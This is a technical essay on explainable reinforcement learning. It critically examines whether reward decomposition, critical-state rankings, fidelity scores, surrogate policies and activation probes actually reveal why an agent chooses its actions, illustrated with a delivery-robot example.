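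This is a serious problem for claims about how an agent was trained. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* compares an agent that receives these shaping rewards with one that doesn't but starts with different action values, based on $\Phi$. The two make the same updates throughout learning, and for a broad class of policies their behaviour is indistinguishable. "It heads for the lift because the engineers rewarded progress" could be true of the first agent and false of the second, and we would have to look at the training code to find out, because even a complete recording of what they did in training wouldn't settle it.

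### Recording the states behind a value

Since the missing information is hard to recover later, Yau and colleagues collect it during training. For each state and action, they keep a *belief map* $H(s,a)$, a table of how often the agent should expect to visit every state and take every action afterwards, with later visits discounted. Whenever Q-learning updates $Q(s,a)$, they also update the map:

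$$H(s,a) \leftarrow H(s,a) + \alpha\big(1_{s,a} + \gamma H(s',a^*) - H(s,a)\big)$$

Here $1_{s,a}$ is a table with a 1 for the current state and action and 0 everywhere else, and $a^*$ is the action with the highest $Q$ in the next state. This is the Q-learning rule with $1_{s,a}$, which marks a visit, in place of the reward.

To check a map, multiply each expected visit by its reward and add up the results. Writing this total as $H(s,a)\cdot R$, the update becomes

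$$H(s,a)\cdot R \leftarrow H(s,a)\cdot R + \alpha\big(r + \gamma H(s',a^*)\cdot R - H(s,a)\cdot R\big)$$

which is the update for $Q$. If both tables start at zero, they agree after every step.

The maps can be informative. In a taxi game, the maps for the best and second-best actions showed two different but equally good routes, an example of the tie in the decision tree. Yau and colleagues also trained a blackjack agent on a small, fixed set of past experience. Its map gave too much weight to going bust after another card, which is consistent with the agent's habit of stopping too early.

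The agreement between $H\cdot R$ and $Q$ is weak evidence by itself that the map records the visits whose rewards went into $Q$. The taxi game has 500 states and 6 actions, so each map has 3,000 entries but only one total to match, and entries with zero reward could take any value without affecting that total. The update rule is much better evidence, because it weights each experience the same way in both tables. With exact tables, the map therefore records those visits.

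For robot A, this would be a good account of where its $Q$ values came from. But it wouldn't show how the robot picks an action, because the robot chooses using $Q$ and would make the same choice if the map were deleted. Yau and colleagues say they don't try to explain the internal computation that gives an action its value.

They also acknowledge that the guarantee fails for deep networks, which start from random values. With deep networks, the map and the action values come from separate networks that can make different mistakes. For example, a map might show the robot falling in the left corridor when the low value for left came from an error about something else.

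### Splitting the value by kind of reward

Reward decomposition splits an action's value by kind of reward. Suppose the delivery robot gets 12 points for delivering its parcel and loses 2 for travelling on the left or 3 for travelling on the right. If the floor of the left corridor is wet, the robot falls there, fails to deliver the parcel and loses 88 points for damage. These parts add up to the returns in the original table.

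| Wet floor | Right | Left | Right minus left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| Travel | −3 | −2 | −1 |
| Damage | 0 | −88 | 88 |
| Total | 9 | −90 | 99 |

Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, draw the last column as a bar chart, which they call a reward difference explanation. Because some agents have ten or more kinds of reward, they also define a shorter version, the *minimal sufficient explanation*. It works as follows:

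1. Add up the disadvantages of the chosen action. Turning right has one, travel, so the total is 1.
2. Take the advantages from the largest down until they outweigh that total. Damage alone does so, with 88.
3. Subtract the smallest selected advantage from the sum of those selected. With only one selected, this leaves 0.
4. Find the smallest set of disadvantages that adds up to more than this. Travel is enough.

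The explanation is then that the robot turns right to avoid damage, despite the longer trip. This reason is sufficient but not necessary. If damage carried no penalty, turning right would still have the higher value, by 12 − 1 = 11, and robot A would still turn right. Delivery would also have been a sufficient reason, and damage is in the explanation only because its bar is longer. An operator who read the explanation might wrongly expect free repairs to change the robot's choice.

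The values also depend on how the agent learns each part. In an older method called HRA, it learns each part separately, as if it were going to maximise that one reward from then on. Suppose one action in the next state leads to gold worth 10, another leads to treasure worth 15, and the agent can't have both. HRA values the state at 25, although the agent can get at most 15. Juozapaitis and colleagues trained an HRA agent in a grid, and it ended up directly below the treasure, walking into a wall until the episode ended. The gold part predicted extra gold for every move that didn't end the episode.

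The drQ method first finds the action with the highest total value in the next state, then uses that action to update the value for each kind of reward. When the values are stored in tables, each one provably converges to its correct share of the optimal policy's value.

Juozapaitis and colleagues warn that explanations based on HRA can mislead, and its parts are bad forecasts. But the HRA agent chooses the action with the highest total, so it walked into the wall because that total included gold it would never collect. The chart therefore shows correctly why the agent chose that action, even though it misstates the consequences. Septon and colleagues, whose agents also update each part separately, say that the decomposed values reflect the agent's "true decision-making policy". That is true of the numbers the agent adds up, but those numbers may not match what it goes on to earn.

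*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* reports a milder case. Its agent played a strategy game and sometimes took random actions during training, including attacks on its own side. The random actions stopped after training, but the learned values still included the penalties for them. The chart therefore showed large penalties for harming friends even when the agent was attacking an enemy.

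In agents like these, the parts affect the choice because the agent adds them up. But the total can be correct even if some of the value is assigned to the wrong kind of reward. If we moved 20 points from damage to delivery in the wet-floor table, the differences would be 32, −1 and 68. They would still add up to 99, and the robot would still turn right, but the chart would be wrong. Each part therefore needs to be compared with rollouts separately.

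CrystalBox makes that comparison, and its estimates for each kind of reward can be very accurate. But Patel and colleagues fit these estimates after the controller was trained, so the estimates play no role in its choice. Their evidence supports the claim that medium picture quality leads to less stalling, but not their claim that the controller prefers medium quality for that reason.

*Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* points out that decomposed values also don't show which aspects of the state they depend on. Robot A might predict damage of 88 because it sees water or because it sees a yellow sign, and the bar would look the same.

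The shaping result gives a way to check these charts. Potential-based shaping adds the same amount, $-\Phi(s)$, to the value of every action in a state, so its bar in a difference chart should be exactly zero. But in Lunar Lander, a game about landing a rocket, Juozapaitis and colleagues found that the shaping rewards for speed and distance had the largest bars, while the rewards for landing safely or crashing hardly mattered. Either these shaping rewards don't have the required form (including the discount factor), or the learned values are wrong.

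### Splitting the value by time

Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, split the value by when each reward should arrive. In their example, a drone can fly up to a treasure chest worth 4 points or down past four coins worth 1 point each. With a discount factor of 0.95, the expected rewards at successive steps are

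$$\text{up: } [0,\ 0,\ 0,\ 0,\ 3.26] \qquad \text{down: } [0,\ 0.95,\ 0.90,\ 0.86,\ 0.81]$$

The discounted total is 3.52 for flying down and 3.26 for the other route, a difference of 0.26. Both routes earn 4 points before discounting, so a drone that chooses by these values flies down only because the coins arrive sooner. We couldn't learn that reason from the difference alone.

To learn the parts, a network outputs one number for each of the next $N$ steps and another for everything later. The first entry in its training target is the reward just received. The remaining entries are the discounted predictions from the next state, each moved one position later, with the last two added together so that the target is the same length as the output.

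Towers and colleagues prove that the parts add up to the ordinary action value, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. The proof applies to the exact expected rewards; a trained network can still predict the correct total while getting the timing of the rewards wrong. When they trained the network on the total alone, it did not learn the correct parts, so they had to train each part against its own target.

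Existing deep Q-networks for Atari video games were retrained to use the method. In Space Invaders, the retrained agent's values predicted a reward every eight or nine steps, about as often as it could shoot an alien. In Seaquest, the charts for firing now and for waiting differed by an early spike and a later one, then converged, which suggests that waiting delayed the reward without losing it.

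The retrained agent chooses its action by adding up the parts, so they are part of its decision but not of the original agent's. In one set of runs, the retrained agents scored 399 in Breakout against the originals' 387, 1,444 against 1,324 in Space Invaders, and 2,756 against 2,433 in Ms. Pacman. They play at least as well as the originals, but probably not in exactly the same way. Before using the retrained agent to explain a move by the original, someone would have to check that both make that move for similar reasons.

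### Influence predictors

Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, leave the agent alone and train extra networks beside it, one for each source of reward. They call these *influence predictors*. The training rule for source $c$ is

$$U_c(s,a) = |r_c| + \gamma \max_{a'} U_c(s',a')$$

This quantity differs from an ordinary action value in two important ways. The absolute value turns penalties into positive numbers, and the maximum is calculated as if the agent will head for this source as directly as it can, even if the source is a danger the agent avoids.

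Suppose the water at the junction is one step beyond a left turn. After a right turn, the robot could still come back, turn left and reach the water two steps later than if it had turned left at first. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the value that Alabdulkarim and colleagues used for the predictors in their simpler test, the damage influence is $0.5 \times 88 = 44$ for left and $0.5^3 \times 88 = 11$ for right. With $\gamma = 0.99$, it is about 87 for left and 85 for right. But the robot's policy never goes back to the water after turning right, so the expected damage after a right turn is zero. The predictors measure how close a danger is, which can be useful, but not the damage expected under the policy.

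Their second test used Crafter, a survival game in which the agent had to find a diamond. They added up the predictors for positive rewards, subtracted those for negative ones, and compared the result with the agent's state values. Over nine runs, the discrepancy averaged 3.13%, which they describe as a high similarity to the agent's policy. But this figure compares two estimates of value, and the agent, an actor-critic trained with PPO, used neither to select actions.

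We should also expect close agreement here. In Crafter, each predictor was a critic that learned about one kind of reward from the agent's own runs. If all the critics are accurate, their signed sum must equal the state value, however the actor works internally.

Even as a test of the individual predictors, 3.13% isn't very demanding. The diamond was worth 50, and every other achievement was worth between -1 and 1. In a state worth 40, an error of 3.13% is about 1.25. The predictor for making swords, for example, could be missing entirely without causing an error that large.

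The simpler test, on a small grid, did compare actions. The action favoured by the combined predictors matched the policy's action 72% of the time, and a classifier trained on the predictors' outputs reached 76%. Agreement rose to 83% where at least one influence was above 0.1, and passed 90% at higher thresholds. Alabdulkarim and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is very high when decisions matter most. However, a strong influence usually means a goal or danger is close, and many different rules would pick the same move there.

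### What the user studies measured

People do seem to learn from these explanations. The question is what they learn, and the studies tested this in three main ways.

One test is to ask people to describe how the agent works. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* gave 124 people reward charts, saliency maps (pictures of which inputs affect the values), both or neither. Researchers marked the descriptions, giving a quarter of the credit for each of four basic facts, such as that the agent maximises its score. People who saw both displays did significantly better than those who saw neither. Only eight participants, all of whom had seen the reward charts, noticed that the agent still predicted a penalty for harming friends. This is good evidence that the charts communicate well, but the study assumed the explanation was accurate and tested how much of it people absorbed. The researchers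 could write the marking scheme because they already knew that the agent chose actions by their total value.

In other studies, people try to work out which rewards the agent prefers, as they did with Amitai and colleagues' simulated cars. A correct answer shows that someone has identified the agent's general priorities, but it doesn't show why a car changed lanes at a particular moment.

The answer key can also overlap with the explanation. Septon and colleagues ran a similar study with Pacman agents whose reward weights didn't match their preferences. An agent with equal weights favored ordinary pills, the least valuable items, because the maze was full of them. The researchers determined each agent's preferences by watching several games and looking at its action values. Participants who saw charts of those same values, split by reward, did much better than the others, but part of their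 advantage may come from having seen evidence used to create the answer key.

The third way is to ask people to predict the agent's next move. Alabdulkarim and colleagues tested 81 people on the small grid, where some coloured shapes carried a penalty. Of those who received experiential explanations, 86% predicted both test episodes correctly, compared with 67% of those who saw average action values and 55% of those who saw no explanation. Only the difference between the experiential and no-explanation groups was statistically significant. The experiential explanations identified the dangerous shapes, which would help people whether that information came from an influence predictor or from the researcher who set the penalties.

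More information didn't always improve predictions. In the strategy game, participants chose among four possible targets at each of 14 decision points. At three of these points, people who saw both displays were the least accurate and people who saw neither were the most accurate. Some of those with both displays tried to account for everything on the screen, while people with neither guessed correctly that the agent would attack the weakest enemy. An explanation can therefore improve or worsen people's predictions whether or not it is faithful.

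None of these scores can measure faithfulness. Suppose participants watch robot A at the junction along with its reward chart. We then secretly replace the robot with robot B, which makes the same turns, but leave A's chart on the screen. The chart now gives a false account of the decision, yet the participants would give the same answers and get the same scores.

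## What fidelity scores based on return can show

Many papers also report a *fidelity score*, which needs no participants. An explanation method ranks the states or steps of an episode by importance. The researchers then replace the agent's action at the top-ranked steps, usually with a random one, let the agent carry on, and measure how far the return falls. A large fall counts as high fidelity. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Yu and Xing, 2025) describes this as the common way to measure how closely an explanation reflects an agent's true policy. In a reverse version, researchers replace the actions at the lowest-ranked steps, and the return should stay about the same.

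### Ways to rank states

The simplest rankings use action values. HIGHLIGHTS, a 2018 method by Amir and Amir, summarises an agent's behaviour by picking out important states. As *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024) sets out, its measure is the gap between the best and worst actions, while Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, compare the best action with the average one:

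$$I_{\text{worst}}(s) = \max_a Q^\pi(s,a) - \min_a Q^\pi(s,a), \qquad I_{\text{mean}}(s) = \max_a Q^\pi(s,a) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_a Q^\pi(s,a)$$

where $K$ is the number of actions. McNamee and Chockler (2021), in *Causal policy ranking*, start from the action the agent took, and measure how much return it would lose on average if a random action replaced it at that step.

At the junction, the three measures give 99, 49.5 and 49.5 on a wet floor, and 1, 0.5 and 0.5 on a dry one. They agree here because the robot always takes the better turn. If it drove left into the water instead, only the third measure would change, to −49.5, because the other two formulas don't include the action the robot took. The importance of 99 is therefore the same whether the robot turns left or right, so it can't explain why the robot made either turn.

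A large gap also doesn't mean the agent was trying to reach that state. *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the example of Pac-Man standing next to food. The state ranks high because eating the food is much better than moving away, but such states aren't necessarily the ones an agent should aim for.

Huang and colleagues also have a measure that doesn't use action values, which treats a state as critical if the policy gives a few actions most of the probability there. This fails for a policy that is nearly deterministic in every state, so they trained their agents with a bonus for acting randomly where the choice matters little. Even then, they found the action-value measure more reliable.

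Other methods learn the ranking. EDGE (2021) relates states to the final reward by fitting a statistical model to recorded episodes. *StateMask* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023) trains a second network that, at each step, either lets the agent act or makes it act randomly. The network learns to randomise many steps while keeping the total reward close to the original, and the steps it does not randomise count as important. In the video game Pong, for example, the agent can move at random while the ball travels away from it, but not when the ball is about to arrive.

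*Learning to Identify Critical States for Reinforcement Learning from Videos* (Liu, Zhuge and colleagues, 2023) uses one network to predict the return from a video of the episode and another to find a small set of frames that is enough for the prediction. The method doesn't use the agent's actions or policy. It can find decisive moments, but it can also find the results of those moments. A frame of the delivery robot stranded in the water predicts a return of −90 perfectly, although by then the robot has no useful choice left.

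### Replacing the top-ranked actions

StateMask's fidelity score, which later work also uses, adjusts the fall in return for the number of steps changed. In an episode of $L$ steps, the researchers find the stretch of $l$ steps with the highest average importance and randomise the actions there. If the reward changes by $d$ on average, and the largest possible change is $d_{\max}$, the score is

$$\log\frac{d}{d_{\max}} - \log\frac{l}{L}$$

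Suppose randomising 10 steps out of 100 causes half of the largest possible loss. The score is then $\log(0.5/0.1) \approx 1.61$. A score of 0 would mean that 10% of the steps caused 10% of that loss.

The score depends on the task as well as the explanation, so scores are comparable only within the same task. A good ranking can score very high in a game with one decisive moment, but if every step matters equally, no ranking can do much better than another.

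In *RICE*, Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2024) used this score to compare StateMask with a simpler way of training the mask. They tested the top 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of steps over 500 episodes, and repeated each experiment three times. The two methods produced masks with similar fidelity, and the simpler method took 16.8% less training time.

A mask has an advantage over action-value rankings in this test because it learns from how random actions affect reward, which is nearly what the test measures. StateMask's higher scores are good evidence that its training worked, but weaker evidence that it would also do better if the test used a different replacement action.

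That choice can reverse the ranking:

| Replacement action | Loss on a dry floor | Loss on a wet floor |
|---|---|---|
| Always left | 0 | 99 |
| Always right | 1 | 0 |
| Random turn | 0.5 | 49.5 |

The robot is the same in every row, but only the wet junction matters if the replacement is "left", and only the dry junction matters if it is "right".

In *Ranking Policy Decisions*, Pouget, Chockler and colleagues (2020) adapted a technique that programmers use to find bugs. Over many runs, they replaced the agent's actions in different sets of states and recorded whether each run earned enough reward to count as a success. A state ranks high if runs tend to succeed when the agent keeps its own action there and fail when that action is replaced. The user can choose the replacement action, and the paper mostly used "repeat the previous action".

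*Pruned policies* test the ranking by following the original policy only in the top-ranked states and taking the default action everywhere else. The table shows how much of the original policy had to be kept to recover 90% of its performance, both with this ranking and with a random one.

| Task | States kept: ranking | States kept: random | Steps using original policy: ranking | Steps using original policy: random |
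|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 31% | 65% | 22% | 69% |
| Pong | 21% | 79% | 42% | 78% |
| Demon Attack | 20% | 99% | 98% | 99% |
| Seaquest | 48% | 94% | 92% | 91% |

The results for CartPole and Pong are impressive on both counts. In Demon Attack, however, the top-ranked 20% of states came up so often that the original policy still chose 98% of the actions, so the result doesn't show that only a fifth of this agent's decisions matter. In six other Atari games, neither ranking recovered 90% of the performance, which Pouget and colleagues attribute to their crude grouping of similar screens.

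McNamee and Chockler ran the same kind of test in 20 small grid worlds with lava, using random actions as replacements. Their more direct estimate of each action's effect did about as well as the earlier ranking.

Both methods rank states one at a time, so they can miss the importance of decisions that back each other up. Suppose the robot has two chances to turn away from the water. Replacing either decision alone barely lowers the return, because the other still keeps the robot out of the water, but replacing both lowers it by 99. Levin and Chockler (2023), in *Clustered Policy Decision Ranking*, rank groups of decisions instead and argue that this describes their importance more accurately. Amitai and colleagues met a related problem when they chose states for COViz by the gap between action values. Their simulated cars had a strong incentive to return to their original path after one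 forced action, so the two paths on the screen were almost identical.

### The circularity objection

Suppose an explanation of a robot's right turn gets a high fidelity score. The case against treating this as evidence about the robot's reasons goes as follows:

1. The explanation is that changing this action would lower the return.
2. The test changes the action and measures the return.
3. A high score therefore confirms that changing the action lowers the return, which is a consequence claim.
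4. The decision claim concerns how the policy arrived at the action.
5. Policies that choose in different ways, like robots A, B and C, can behave identically throughout the test and get the same score.
6. The score therefore can't establish the decision claim.

Calling the first three steps circular is slightly too harsh, because the ranking may come from a critic and the test from new rollouts, so the explanation can fail. For example, a critic that mistakenly gave left and right the same value on a wet floor would rank that junction last. The test would expose the mistake, but it would be a mistake about the consequences of the actions.

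A defender could most easily object to the fifth step. Robots A, B and C are invented, and real agents that compare returns may tend to choose better when a lot is at stake. A high score would then be some evidence that an agent compares returns. But good behaviour in important states seems to be weak evidence of any particular way of choosing, because training on reward pushes every kind of agent to get high-stakes choices right. Pouget and colleagues compared a good and a bad policy in CartPole and found that they chose the same action in 80% of the highest-ranked 10% of states. CartPole has only two actions, so even random policies would agree about half the time. The two policies differed mostly in lower-ranked states.

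*Know your Trajectory* shows how easily a test of consequences can turn into an explanation of a decision. It ranks whole paths by the average of

$$\Big[\max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)\Big] \times \left|\frac{V(s)}{V(s_{\text{final}})}\right|$$

The second factor is meant to measure how close the agent is to its goal. In Lunar Lander, the five paths ranked highest with this factor included had an average return of 207.13, compared with 116.87 for those ranked highest by the gap in action values alone. They took 319 steps on average, while the others all ran to the limit of 1,000.

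The paper counts this as success because its goal is to find the agent's best behaviour, and for that purpose it is a clear improvement. But the paper then explains the path with the best outcome in the top-ranked group by showing that forced deviations from it do worse. The collection included good and bad paths from throughout training, and most changes to one of the best paths in such a collection will probably make it worse, whatever the agent's reasons were.

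Some alternatives did better than the path that the simpler ranking selected, and the paper treats this as a sign that the explanation is confusing or incorrect. But agents sometimes take bad paths, and people may need explanations of those too. A test that expects every alternative to do worse would reject even a faithful explanation of a mistake, such as when a faulty critic causes an agent to turn right on a dry floor.

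StateMask (Cheng et al.) aims only to find the steps that matter most to the final reward, which it distinguishes from explaining individual actions. Replacing actions and measuring reward is a sensible way to test whether it finds those steps. Readers will be misled, however, if they take "fidelity" to mean that the explanation describes how the policy chose its actions.

### When the consequence claim is enough

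An engineer often needs to know only where to look for faults, where to collect more training data, or when a person should be ready to take over, not why the policy chose an action.

*RICE* provides good evidence for this reply. Cheng and colleagues continued training partly trained agents, starting some episodes from the states that their mask ranked as most critical, then repeated the process with randomly chosen states. In a driving task, the reward rose from 10.30 to 17.03 with the mask's states, but only to 11.72 with random ones. In a network-defence task, it rose from −23.64 to −20.02 with the mask's states and fell to −25.94 with random ones. In Hopper, a simulated jumping robot, the two results were too close to distinguish (3,664 and 3,649, with standard deviations of 21 and 39).

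The reward after retraining also depends on how engineers use the ranking. An earlier method that restarted training only from critical states lowered the driving reward to 7.62. Cheng and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting, and their own method mixes critical states with ordinary starting points.

The simpler mask in *RICE* also has a weakness for debugging, because its justification assumes that a random action is never better on average than the agent's own, in any state. This is false wherever the agent makes a bad enough mistake. The robot whose faulty critic makes it turn right on dry floors earns 9 there, while a random turn would earn 9.5. Since training rewards the mask for high returns and for randomising, the mask would learn to randomise this turn. The dry junction would then rank as unimportant, and the wet junction, where the robot already turns correctly, as critical.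 The robot would still get some practice on dry floors from the ordinary starting points, but an engineer following the ranking would look away from the fault.

Cheng and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem when they note that an agent may already take the best action in a critical state, so more practice there helps little. A ranking for debugging should therefore also reflect whether some other action would have done better, which a score based only on losses doesn't measure.

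Huang and colleagues tested whether seeing a policy's critical states helps people decide when to take control from it. They divided 72 people into six groups and introduced them to a policy that plays Pong. Five groups each saw a set of critical states that the researchers had put together, and four of these sets had a deliberate flaw. The sixth group learned only that the policy won 95% of the time. People who saw the policy take a wrong action in a critical state trusted it much less, but leaving out a critical state or adding a false one had no significant effect on trust. Almost half of those who had seen only correct behaviour would still have taken control in a similar state, although they had no need to.

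The reply helps identify where a different action would change the outcome, as long as the replacement resembles the error that people worry about. A manager with many robots and one human supervisor should have the supervisor watch the wet junctions. The reply doesn't help the manager learn what could cause a wrong turn, because robots A and C get the same fidelity scores even though only robot C depends on the yellow sign.

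### Agreement with a simpler policy

Researchers also commonly train a simple *surrogate*, such as a small decision tree, to imitate the agent, then report how often the two choose the same action. This score seems to measure the agent's decisions more directly than return does, since it compares actions instead of their results.

The score depends heavily on which states the researchers count. In *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box Agent?*, Bewley (2020) distinguishes agreement on the states the original agent visits, on those the surrogate visits when it is in control, and on states that are interesting for some other reason. These scores can differ because a single different action may lead the surrogate to states the original never visits.

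Suppose a surrogate copies the delivery robot perfectly except that it always turns left at the junction. An ordinary trip takes 10 decisions. After a left turn on a wet floor, the surrogate spins its wheels for another 99 decisions, and the robot would have tried to reverse at every one of them. Over 1,000 episodes, the scores are:

| States counted | Agreement |
|---|---|
| States the robot visits | 9,980 of 10,000 (99.8%) |
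| States the surrogate visits | 9,800 of 11,800 (83%) |
| Wet junctions only | 0 of 20 (0%) |

The surrogate gets every wet junction wrong and earns 8.0 on average instead of 9.98, but it would look almost perfect to someone who read only the first row.

Bewley describes earlier work on simulated driving in which the largest decision trees matched the original policies on more than 99.9% of unseen test cases, but medium-sized trees were about twice as good at avoiding crashes.

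Recent work still finds that a surrogate can agree with the agent more often than another does and yet earn less return. Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, recorded the states that trained agents visited and fitted surrogates to the agents' actions in them. For a deep Q-network in Lunar Lander, a decision tree agreed with the agent in 78.0% of states and earned 45.6% of its return, while a logistic regression agreed in 73.0% of states and earned 198.4% of its return. Their earlier method fitted surrogates to a small number of states near the boundaries between actions, with only 36 such states in Ms. Pacman. Qian and Zhao (2026), in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, report that one of these surrogates had 82.9% agreement but performed badly, while another had 54.7% agreement and performed better than the original agent.

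Qian and colleagues conclude that return should be the main measure and agreement a secondary one. That makes sense for someone who wants to replace the network with a simpler policy. Bewley argues that return is the wrong choice for someone who wants to understand the network, because a surrogate that performs better may hide the original's limitations. For example, the logistic regression that gets almost twice the return of the Lunar Lander agent evidently doesn't share whatever limited that agent's performance.

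High agreement can also be trivial. In two Atari games, one of the agents in *ReShap* took the same action at every step, so a surrogate could match it perfectly by repeating that action. Qian and colleagues rightly call these results uninformative. A useful baseline for any agreement score is a surrogate that always takes the agent's most common action.

Even perfect agreement between a surrogate and a policy doesn't establish how the policy makes its decisions. For example, a surrogate with the rule "turn right if there is a yellow sign, otherwise turn left" will match all three robots at every junction they meet, although only robot C decides by that rule.

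## Ablations: removing parts of the agent or of its training

Robots A, B and C make the same turns at the junction, so to find out why they turn we have to change something inside them or in their training. An ablation removes or disables a part and checks whether behaviour changes. A decision claim is about the trained agent's computation, so testing it requires changing that computation, while testing a training claim requires changing the rewards or experiences the agent learned from.

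### Deleting the critic

Deleting the critic stored on robot B's computer wouldn't affect the robot's steering, which doesn't use the critic. That rules out the explanation that the robot turned right because its critic assigned a higher value to turning right. The actor could still estimate returns itself, since it may contain information about value that its designers didn't intend it to learn.

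Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, found information about state values in the actors of agents trained with PPO on 16 video games. Some agents had separate actor and critic networks, while in others the two shared most of a network. The separate actor's internal features carried 37% more information about state values than the shared network's features did, although the separate actor was not trained to predict value. Garcin and colleagues attribute this to the critic's role in training, where its estimates affect how the actor changes and therefore which states the agent visits. The states visited by agents with separate networks contained more information about their own value, while the fraction of that information the actor kept did not differ significantly between the designs. Deleting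 the critic after training would not reverse these effects. In the shared design, deleting the critic's output would also leave in place the layers that the critic's training had shaped.

Language models can hold value information in the same way. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) takes the value estimates for training from the model's own internal states.

An actor's probabilities can even encode value differences exactly. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, use a standard result about an ideal policy that maximises return plus a bonus for acting randomly. If $\tau$ sets the size of the bonus and $Q^*$ includes it, then

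$$\log \pi^*(a\mid s) - \log \pi^*(b\mid s) = \frac{Q^*(s,a) - Q^*(s,b)}{\tau}$$

If left is better by 1 and $\tau = 1$, this policy goes left about 73% of the time, and we could work back from the 73% to the difference of 1. This doesn't support the decision claim, because we can do the same with any policy that gives every action some probability, by multiplying its log-probabilities by $\tau$ and calling the results action values. Robot B with a little randomness added would have such values too, even though it would still be reacting to the sheen of water. Xu and colleagues offer the formula only as a reason to look for value information inside a model.

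### Editing the numbers an agent reads

On a wet floor, robot A compares its estimates of −90 for left and 9 for right. If we add 98 to the estimate for left, it should still turn right, and if we add 100, it should turn left. Adding 100 to the same estimate in robot B's stored critic should not change which way robot B turns.

An edit that changes the action doesn't by itself show that the robot chooses by expected return. An actor network also produces a score for each action, and adding enough to the score for left will make the robot go left, even though that score may have nothing to do with expected return. In robot A, the design guarantees that the edited number is an estimate of return, and the edit confirms that the choice depends on it.

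Most networks don't have labelled values to edit, so researchers have to find them. They usually use a *linear probe*, a weighted sum trained to predict some quantity from a network's internal activations. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain information about that quantity. Researchers then edit the activations along the probe's direction and watch what the agent does.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) probed an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them. The agent has no built-in model of the game. Their probes used the 32 activations that a layer keeps for each square to predict whether the agent would later step onto the square or push a box off it, and in which direction. Together, the predictions traced routes from boxes to targets.

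To test whether the agent relies on these routes, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. Without any edits, the agent takes the short route. They edited the agent's activations by adding the probe's direction for "never" at squares on the short route and the probe's direction for a particular move at the start of the long route. They counted an edit as successful if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

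| Layer edited | Agent's own route: probe | Agent's own route: random | Box's route: probe | Box's route: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random edits were similar in size but came from untrained probes. They worked surprisingly often, and their success varied widely between probes, probably because almost any disturbance along the short route can divert the agent from it. Against this baseline, the 56.2% in the first layer is much less impressive than it looks on its own, but the other results are strong.

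Later work on another agent of the same design strengthens the case. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found that individual channels of the network store the planned moves, so they could read the plan without a probe. They erased what the channels had stored from earlier steps but let them respond to recent input, which keeps the activations closer to those that occurred in training. Erasing the 59 channels that hold paths cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while erasing the 37 others cut it by 10.5%. To compare equal numbers of channels, they also erased random sets of 37 path channels, which still cut the share by 41.3%. When they edited the channels for box movements to make the agent take a different action of their choosing, it did so 86.3% of the time.

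"It pushed the box up because its plan ran that way" therefore looks like a faithful explanation of what these agents do. It isn't quite the decision claim, because a plan is a set of moves and not a rating of returns. Bush and colleagues show examples in which the agent drops a blocked route for a longer one, which suggests that it evaluates its plans somehow. But their edits changed the plan itself and didn't test what makes the agent prefer one plan to another.

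*Represented but Not Used* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2026) looked for values directly in three language models that moved through a small grid or bought products in a simulated web shop. In the grid, a probe predicted how far the agent would be from its goal after each possible move, given the obstacles seen so far. In the shop, it predicted which of two products would lead to the higher average score over 40 continuations.

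The probes did well even where the agents did badly. In 34% to 58% of the grid states, depending on the model, the probe picked the best move while the agent picked a worse one. The reverse happened in less than 2%. In the shop the figures were 40% to 44% and 8% to 13%. An agent that always took the action the probe rated highest could not produce these results. (The probe did have an advantage, because it learned from correct answers. It shows that the model had the information, and the model may never have turned it into a rating.)

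Editing the activations along the probe's direction had small and inconsistent effects on the choice. Luo and colleagues then built a second kind of edit. They measured how the activations $h$ differ between cases whose values $v$ differ, and fitted

$$\Delta h \approx B\,\Delta v$$

Edits based on $B$ moved the agents' preferences towards the better action more consistently, mainly in the later layers. Random edits of the same size and edits fitted to shuffled pairs did not. Using the probe to choose a target and $B$ to push towards it raised one model's success in the grid from 14% to 30%.

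The second edit could work even if value doesn't control the choice, because $B$ picks up everything that changes along with value. If we fitted $B$ to robot C's activations on wet and dry floors, it would include the yellow sign, and the edit would steer the robot by making it "see" a sign. Something similar could happen in the shop, where products that share words with the customer's request tend to have higher values. The second edit is therefore a good way to improve these agents, but weaker evidence about why they chose as they did.

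Other models may well compute values. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 3 70B simple reinforcement-learning problems in its prompt. They found internal features that closely match the error term in Q-learning, and editing these features indicated that the model uses them to compute action values.

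### Replaying the training without its bad experiences

Engineers can test a claim about training by removing a reward or a set of experiences and training the agent again. But the new agent will explore differently. A robot trained without the damage penalty would probably enter wet corridors more often, so its behaviour would reflect both the missing penalty and a different set of experiences. This isn't a problem for predicting what another training run would produce, but it makes it harder to say which experiences shaped the original robot.

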